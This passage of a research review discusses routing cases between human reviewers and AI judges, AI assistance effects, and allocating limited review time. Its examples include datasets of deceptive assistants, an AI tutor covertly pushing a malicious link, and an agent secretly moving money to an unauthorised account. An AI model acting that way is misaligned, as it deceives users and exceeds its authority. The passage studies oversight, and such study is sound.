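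The wording of the rules also left too much room for interpretation. Adding the worked examples changed the router's choice of judge on 20 of 54 logic puzzles. Its output described the same puzzles as mechanical work when it assigned them to people and as formal reasoning when it assigned them to the AI.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, derived rules for when to rely on the AI from data on the task itself instead of borrowing them from another study. Their software found groups of similar cases in which people had relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. They found that teaching people these rules can make human-AI teams more accurate at detecting objects and answering questions. Their method requires past cases with known answers, which a company entering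 a new domain may not have.

### Corrections that both kinds of router missed

Confidence and written rules found somewhat different human corrections, so a company could combine them. With Sonnet as the AI, the written rules captured 191 corrections that self-consistency missed, and self-consistency captured 26 that the rules missed.

On the household tasks, the deceptive messages and the suspicious agents, however, both methods missed the same 59% or so of the corrections that people could have made. On the other five datasets, they jointly missed only 3% with Sonnet and 4% with Gemini. These low figures are much less encouraging than they look, because the written rules sent people nearly all of the web-search questions and probably most of the cultural ones. A router that sends people every question misses no corrections, but it also loses every answer that only the AI got right. The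 59% is more informative, because on those three datasets neither method sent people enough of the questions where they could have corrected the AI.

### Signals from inside a model

A model's internal calculations might reveal doubts that its answers don't show. Researchers with access to them can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether an answer is right. Most companies don't give outsiders that access to their best models, so Shi and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. They compared several methods:

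- **Probes of completed answers**, which predict whether Qwen's answer is right
- **Confidence LoRA**, a small trained addition to the model that makes the same prediction from the question, the reasoning and the answer
- **SWAG-LoRA**, which averages the predictions of many slightly different versions of such an addition
- **An oracle-trained probe**, which reads only the question and predicts whether to choose the person or Qwen

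None of the routing methods consistently beat the better judge. Qwen was much weaker than people overall, partly because it got only 8% of the web-search questions right, so always choosing people was hard to improve on. The oracle-trained probe chose people on 95.8% of questions and got 13 more right than people alone, while an oracle router would have got roughly 330 more right.

With the other methods, capturing more human corrections also meant more unnecessary refusals. Confidence LoRA captured 59 of the 63 available corrections on unsafe household tasks but introduced 16 unnecessary refusals on safe tasks. SWAG-LoRA captured 30 corrections and introduced seven unnecessary refusals.

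Trained estimators look more promising for repeated mistakes. In the earlier study's records of AI agents with secret tasks, Qwen gave five identical answers to 62% of the questions. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.56 there, and Confidence LoRA reached 0.67. A score based on whether Qwen's other answers to the same question were right reached 0.90. No router could use that score in practice, but it shows that Qwen's mistakes depended mostly on the question, so a better method could learn to predict them.

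Such methods may still fail on new kinds of questions, as the written rules did. *No Answer Needed* (2025) tested probes that use only the question. Probes trained on trivia also predicted accuracy on other factual datasets but were near chance on arithmetic problems.

Reading a second model's internals may help. In one test by Tan and colleagues, adding a probe of another model raised the AUROC on repeated errors from 0.73 to 0.83. They also found that a large Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model repeated an error. Sonnet and Gemini share more errors than that figure might suggest, so a second model could be less useful for judging safety questions.

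### Candidate answers and subtasks

Assistance is meant to make people more accurate before a router chooses between them and the AI. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds. In the first, Sonnet suggested up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's ranking and confidence to discourage people from simply copying the top-ranked answer. In the second, Gemini divided the question into subtasks, filled in the answers for which it had high confidence and left the rest to the person.

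The table compares committee answers without and with help. The last row follows from each model's error rate.

| | Candidate answers, scored against Sonnet | Subtasks, scored against Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| **Human accuracy overall** | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| **Where the model was right** | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| **Where the model was wrong** | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
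| **Opportunity** | 12.7% → 7.1% | 13.2% → 8.0% |

AI assistance barely changed overall human accuracy, but people who had it corrected about 200 fewer of each model's errors. Even an oracle router can't recover corrections that people didn't make.

These comparisons are observational. The researchers collected the three sets of answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. On the household tasks, 11 people worked alone, 21 saw candidate answers and 43 saw subtasks. Some of the difference could come from who took part. The assistants also couldn't search the web, while the versions of Sonnet and Gemini used for scoring could on two datasets. The assistants' lack of search probably explains why candidate answers lowered accuracy on web-search questions by 26 points.

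*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some after seeing a language model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but didn't make them faster. The model then scored much higher against those labels than against labels from people working alone. A company that uses assisted labels as its reference answers will therefore underestimate how often its AI is wrong.

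Hiding Sonnet's ranking didn't stop people from choosing the answer it ranked first. When that answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on deceptive messages and 16% on preferred replies. They may have inferred the ranking from the written reasons. In one conversation, an assistant assumed the user was male and said that eating disorders were statistically less likely in the user's demographic group. It then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three people working alone called this deceptive, which matched the label. Sonnet's reason for "no" was that the assistant had truthfully admitted it didn't know, and two of the three people who read that reason answered "no".

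The earlier study, by Xu and colleagues, found a milder effect. It showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Individual accuracy rose from 43% to 61% on questions the model got right and from 19% to 25% on those it got wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. Candidate answers may do less harm when the model is unsure, because its second choice is then more likely to be right. The router's threshold would send people these low-confidence questions, but not the model's confident mistakes, where showing its answers could do the most harm.

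### How subtasks lost the question

Subtasks failed in a more basic way in the earlier study. GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, answered them, sent any part with confidence below 0.8 to a person, and combined the answers into a verdict.

In one conversation, an AI tutor discussed gardening while secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The task was to judge whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening advice, such as removing weeds, choosing ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them concerned the tutor's behaviour, so a person could have answered all ten perfectly without helping to detect the manipulation.

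The confidence threshold made this worse. GPT-5-mini had high confidence in its answers about gardening, and only 4% of subtasks across the tutoring conversations went to people. In another record, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about matters such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered all of them itself. None covered whether the agent was acting suspiciously.

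When questions were split into subtasks, the final answer was wrong on all 17 deception questions in this part of the test, while people working alone got nine right. Guessing would be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so many of the final answers probably didn't address the question. Subtasks did better when answering the parts was enough to answer the whole question. On 20 questions that needed a web search, they raised accuracy from 45% to 55%, because people could look up each linked fact separately.

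Shi and colleagues tried to fix this by having Gemini state the overall aim and explain how each subtask served it. People given these subtasks judged 71.7% of the suspicious agents correctly, up from about 61% for people working alone. But Gemini alone also scored 71.7%, so people may mostly have reproduced its verdicts. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in most sessions it left the person nothing to answer.

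Sometimes a subtask repeated the original question. For one pair of chatbot replies, Gemini's last subtask was to pick the better reply overall, and Gemini had already filled in its own choice. All three people working alone chose the reply the user preferred, while all three people with subtasks chose the other one.

Routing did not reliably undo this loss. People who had seen subtasks were more confident, so a router that compared confidence chose them more often. With individual answers on seven datasets, combining Gemini with these people was 0.5 points less accurate than combining it with people who had worked alone, a difference that could be due to chance. With committee answers on all eight datasets, combining Gemini with people who had seen subtasks was slightly more accurate.

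Shi and colleagues suggest collecting a person's own judgement before showing any advice. That would preserve the independent answer even if the person later changed it, and the router could use either one. Another option is to show evidence without a verdict, which helped some raters in the fact-checking study. Both approaches still need testing on questions where the AI is confidently wrong.

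## Dividing a limited amount of human review among cases

Even a good router may pick out more cases than people have time to review. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewer hours should spend each minute where it expects the largest reduction in harm. For any class of cases:

value of a minute = (human accuracy − AI accuracy) × cost of an error ÷ minutes per case

The learning-to-defer loss described earlier is simpler, because it counts every error equally and ignores how long a review takes.

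Suppose an AI judges 1,000 cases a week across three classes, and reviewers have 1,000 minutes. The last two columns show what happens if they spend all that time on one class.

| | Cases | AI right | People right | Minutes per case | Cases reviewed | Extra right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Class A** | 200 | 60% | 75% | 5 | 200 | 30 |
| **Class B** | 100 | 70% | 90% | 20 | 50 | 10 |
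| **Class C** | 700 | 95% | 90% | 5 | 200 | −10 |

People have their largest advantage over the AI in class B, but each case there takes four times as long to review as one in class A, so the same review time corrects three times as many answers in A. Class B should come first only if an error there does more than three times as much harm as one in A. If it does five times as much, reviewing B prevents as much harm as correcting 50 errors in A, while reviewing A corrects 30. People are no better than the AI in class C, so it should get only a small random audit.

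This ranking can be wrong if the estimates behind it are wrong. If people were actually right on 65% of class A, reviewing it would also gain only 10 right answers.

### Triage by predicted error

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) treats automation as this kind of allocation problem. Each case gets a triage score, the predicted human error minus the predicted algorithm error. The algorithm handles the cases with the highest scores, and people divide their time among the rest.

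They tested it on deciding, from photographs of the back of the eye, which patients needed to see a specialist for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by high blood sugar. The reference answer was a grade that several doctors agreed on after discussion. One neural network made the diagnosis. Two smaller networks predicted, for each photograph, whether doctors would disagree with one another and whether the first network's diagnosis would differ from the doctors'.

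Doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of the photographs and the algorithm on 4%. The best division of the photographs between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, or five fewer errors per 1,000 patients than the algorithm alone. The researchers compared many divisions on the same photographs, so the estimated gain may be slightly too high, but they found the same pattern in a second dataset.

A single doctor was more likely than the algorithm to be right on only about 5% of the photographs. Some of the gain came from second opinions. If the algorithm handles three-quarters of the photographs, four doctors can read each remaining photograph without increasing the total number of readings. The human accuracy used in the allocation rule therefore depends on how much effort people put into a case.

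In class A, for example, if three independent reviewers are each right 75% of the time, their majority answer will be right 84% of the time. The two extra readings take 10 minutes and raise accuracy by about 9 points, which is a gain of 0.94 right answers per 100 minutes. Starting on class B would gain 1.0 right answers per 100 minutes, so it is a slightly better use of the next 100 minutes. In practice, reviewers share some mistakes, so extra readings help less than this.

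Raghu and colleagues also found a group containing 44% of the photographs on which the algorithm made no errors. Using only the algorithm's own uncertainty, they could find an error-free group of 35%. A hospital that considers an algorithm's mistake much worse than a doctor's could still automate these cases. But the researchers chose the cutoffs for these groups by looking at the results, so a hospital would have to confirm them on new patients.

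### Queues with limited capacity

On a large platform, posts arrive constantly, and a harmful post does damage for as long as it stays up. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

Platforms often use two fixed thresholds and have people review the posts that score between them, as in decision referral for breast screening. Suppose reviewers can handle 100 posts an hour, and 60 posts an hour fall between the thresholds at night and 150 in the evening. Reviewers have spare time at night, but in the evening the queue grows by 50 posts an hour, so after four hours a new post waits two hours for review.

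Fixed thresholds can also send the wrong posts to human reviewers. Suppose the AI can recognise two types of post but can't tell posts of the same type apart. Every post of the first type is very slightly harmful. In the second type, half the posts are seriously harmful and half are fine. The first type is closer to the borderline, so a threshold on average harm selects those posts, and the reviewers remove all of them, as the AI would have done. Reviewing the second type would change the decision on half of its posts.

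Lykouris and Weng propose sending a post to human reviewers only if the harm a review is expected to prevent, over the whole time the post would stay up, exceeds the harm from delaying other reviews. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so a review must be expected to prevent more harm when the queue is long.

This rule provably handles posts that stay up for a long time much better than the AI alone or people alone. Loss here is measured against an ideal policy with the same number of reviewers. If the longest lifetime of a post quadruples, the guaranteed limit on the rule's average loss only doubles, while the loss with the AI alone or people alone can quadruple.

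The proof assumes that reviewers are always right. Where they aren't, the benefit of a review depends on how much better the human judges the case than the AI does, and the benefit can be negative.

### Random audits of confident decisions

Nobody discovers the AI's mistakes on posts that people never review, and an AI that learns only from reviewed posts will keep making those mistakes. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a separate queue, holding at most one post at a time, for posts whose labels would most improve the AI's later decisions.

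That queue still depends on the system's estimate of its own uncertainty. To find errors that nobody expects, people also need to check a random sample of the decisions the AI is confident about.

Errors that all the evaluators share can be common. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had eight configurations of OpenAI's GPT-4o sort questions put to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. All eight agreed on about 900 of 1,199 questions. On 191 of those, about a fifth, their answer differed from the human coders' label. The coders were probably wrong on some of them, but a router that sends questions to a person when the configurations disagree would not have sent any of the 191.

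The same study shows that one confidence threshold can create very different amounts of review work. The eight configurations had almost the same accuracy (68% to 70%), but a threshold of 0.99 flagged from 0.9% to 41% of their answers for review. At five minutes per flagged answer, 1,200 questions would require between one and 41 hours of review. The difference arose partly because the score did not always measure confidence in the final answer. A company that changes its prompt should therefore check how many cases its threshold now sends to people.

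In the example with three classes, setting aside 100 minutes a week would let reviewers read 20 random cases from class C once each, but would mean about three fewer right answers in class A. One reviewer's opinion is not enough to identify the AI's errors, though. If the AI is right on 95% of yes-or-no cases in class C, people are right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent, the reviewer is wrong in about two-thirds of their disagreements. A panel or a later outcome has to settle the disputed cases, which takes extra time.

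After four weeks, the 80 audited cases should contain about four AI errors. Twelve would be strong evidence that the AI has become worse on this class. Reading the errors can also help identify a niche. If all four are posts in one dialect that makes up a tenth of the class, that dialect is a good candidate, and reviewers should then test it on fresh cases.

Audits can also show when humans no longer outperform the AI on a class of cases. The company should keep recording the AI's answers in class A, even though it uses the human answers, and get reference answers for the disputed cases. If human and AI mistakes are independent, about 150 cases give an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point human advantage, so one week's cases are enough to check each model update. If a new model is right on 75% of class A, human review there adds nothing, and the reviewers' time should go to class B.

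### Choosing which training labels people supply

Companies face a similar choice when they collect training data for chatbots. Raters see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict these preferences, and the company trains its chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. An AI can choose between the replies more cheaply than people can, so the company has to decide which pairs need a human rater.

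Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a router for this called HyPER, using a set of more than 10,000 pairs that both people and GPT-4 had labelled. Miranda's *Hybrid preferences* (2024), a post introducing the work, explains the method:

1. Train reward models on different mixtures of human and AI labels, and score each one on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.
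2. Fit a regression that predicts this score from the kinds of pairs that people labelled, such as those with long prompts or very similar replies.
3. Predict the scores of many new mixtures without training on them, and use the mixture with the highest prediction.

Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures did 7% to 13% better on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels. On other benchmarks, where the reward model had to pick the best of several replies, the gain was 2% to 3%. The smaller figure is probably the better guide, because HyPER chose its mixtures to do well on RewardBench. On the original dataset, training on a mixture with about 37% human labels beat training on human labels alone.

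Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex, such as those with several requirements. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person and that the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for AI. A company can assess a prompt's safety concerns and complexity before anyone labels the replies. However, the study measured which labels produced a better reward model, not whether people were right more often on those prompts. It also used GPT-4, which is now a very old model.

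*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for individual AI labels that are probably wrong. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The reward model mostly learns the patterns that GPT-4o applied consistently, so a label that doesn't fit them is suspicious. People relabel some of the pairs that fit poorly, and the system automatically reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with the reward model. It then trains a new reward model on the corrected labels and repeats the process.

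The table shows how often the labels or the reward model matched human preferences.

| | GPT-4o alone | With targeted human labels | Share of pairs labelled by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot replies** | 74.7% | 89.6% | 6% |
| **Summaries** | 78.8% | 88.0% | 7% |

Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped only slightly. For chatbot replies, each targeted label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a random one. Five rounds without new human labels raised accuracy on chatbot replies only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

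These gains are far larger than those of the routers for safety questions, probably in part because the right answer here is whatever people prefer. RLTHF only has to find the AI's mistakes, while a router for factual or safety questions also has to predict when people will be wrong. In RLTHF, people also check a small sample of the confident labels, fewer than 0.1% of the pairs from the group that fits best, in case GPT-4o has misunderstood the task altogether.

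### Asking specialists only what they can answer

Some cases need more knowledge than any one reviewer has. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from answers that only rule out a possibility.

Each possible answer belongs to one specialist's field. For every case, the researchers' method picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the right answer is in that field. A "yes" gives the right answer, and a "no" rules out one option. If there are K options, and q is the share of "no" cases in which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out, then:

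estimated accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one in 270 of 300 cases, so q is 0.9. The AI's estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%. The formula works because an AI that is right 70% of the time is wrong in 30% of cases, and a randomly chosen wrong option matches its wrong answer in a third of those, or 10% of all cases.

A "no" carries less information than a full answer. With four options and an AI that is 70% accurate, a company needs about 3.9 times as many "no" answers as full answers to get an equally precise estimate. With 16 options and an AI that is 20% accurate, it needs 71 times as many.

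Yin and colleagues generated the "no" answers from known right answers instead of asking real specialists. On medical exam questions, estimates of the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-nano from 300 such answers averaged 92.7%, the same as its accuracy on the full set. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate was 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, while ordinary labels gave 19%. Real specialists would sometimes be wrong or have overlapping fields, which would make the estimates less reliable.

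A hospital checking only one AI could more simply send each case to the specialist in the field the AI named. Each "no" would mean the AI had made an error, and the share of "yes" answers would be its accuracy. If the hospital instead chooses specialists at random, it can reuse their answers to score any later model.

The same idea could help with code, because engineers who can't find the cause of a fault can often rule out the part they maintain.

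### What reviewers do with their cases

An allocation plan can fail if reviewers don't work as expected. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people who had experience marking student work had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started by re-marking every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. One looked for students who might fail because of an AI mistake. This approach is close to the allocation rule, and it was also more satisfying.

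Participants suggested grouping the important cases and removing the "accept" button, so that reviewers don't feel they have to approve every mark. Faas and colleagues did not test whether these changes would help people find more errors.

#### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note that fewer than 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks contain a target.

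Adding known targets can help people find rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched screens full of the letter L for a T, which appeared on only 10% of screens. They found more of the Ts when the researchers added 50 extra trials with feedback, whether all the extra trials contained a T or only half. In later experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the added targets resembled the real ones. The benefit seemed to come from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback.

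These were simple visual searches, so the effect may differ for people reviewing AI decisions. If it carries over, it will be worst in random audits. The AI is wrong on 40% of class A but only 5% of class C, so an auditor could easily get used to approving everything. A company could mix in some known AI errors, but these would probably do little to help auditors notice unfamiliar kinds of error, which is the main purpose of the audit. Having auditors answer each case before they see the AI's answer may work better.

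#### Work labelled as AI's

Reviewers may also correct a mistake differently when they think an AI made it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to each review one piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Depending on the version, the work deserved either 8 or 2. Teachers were randomly told either that the mark came from a colleague or that it came from an AI.

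When teachers saw a mark that was too harsh and thought a colleague had given it, their own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark. The gap was 22% larger when they thought an AI had given it. When the mark was too generous, who they thought had given it made no significant difference. The teachers didn't need to discover the mistake, because a checklist showed which parts of the work were right, but they were less willing to overrule a harsh mark if they thought it came from an AI.

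The reason is unclear. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent, but the teachers rated AI markers as less able than human ones in both situations. The effect seemed strongest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though some of these differences could be due to chance.

Seeing an AI's answer can also make people work less hard. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Warnings may make people more alert. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of the others. But people can notice an error without correcting it, and warnings did not prevent over-reliance in DeepMind's fact-checking study.

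A company should therefore measure human accuracy under the conditions in which its reviewers will work. If seeing the AI's answers lowers their accuracy on class A from 75% to 70%, the same 1,000 minutes will gain 20 right answers instead of 30. The company should then review class B first if an error there does more than twice as much harm as an error in class A, instead of more than three times as much.
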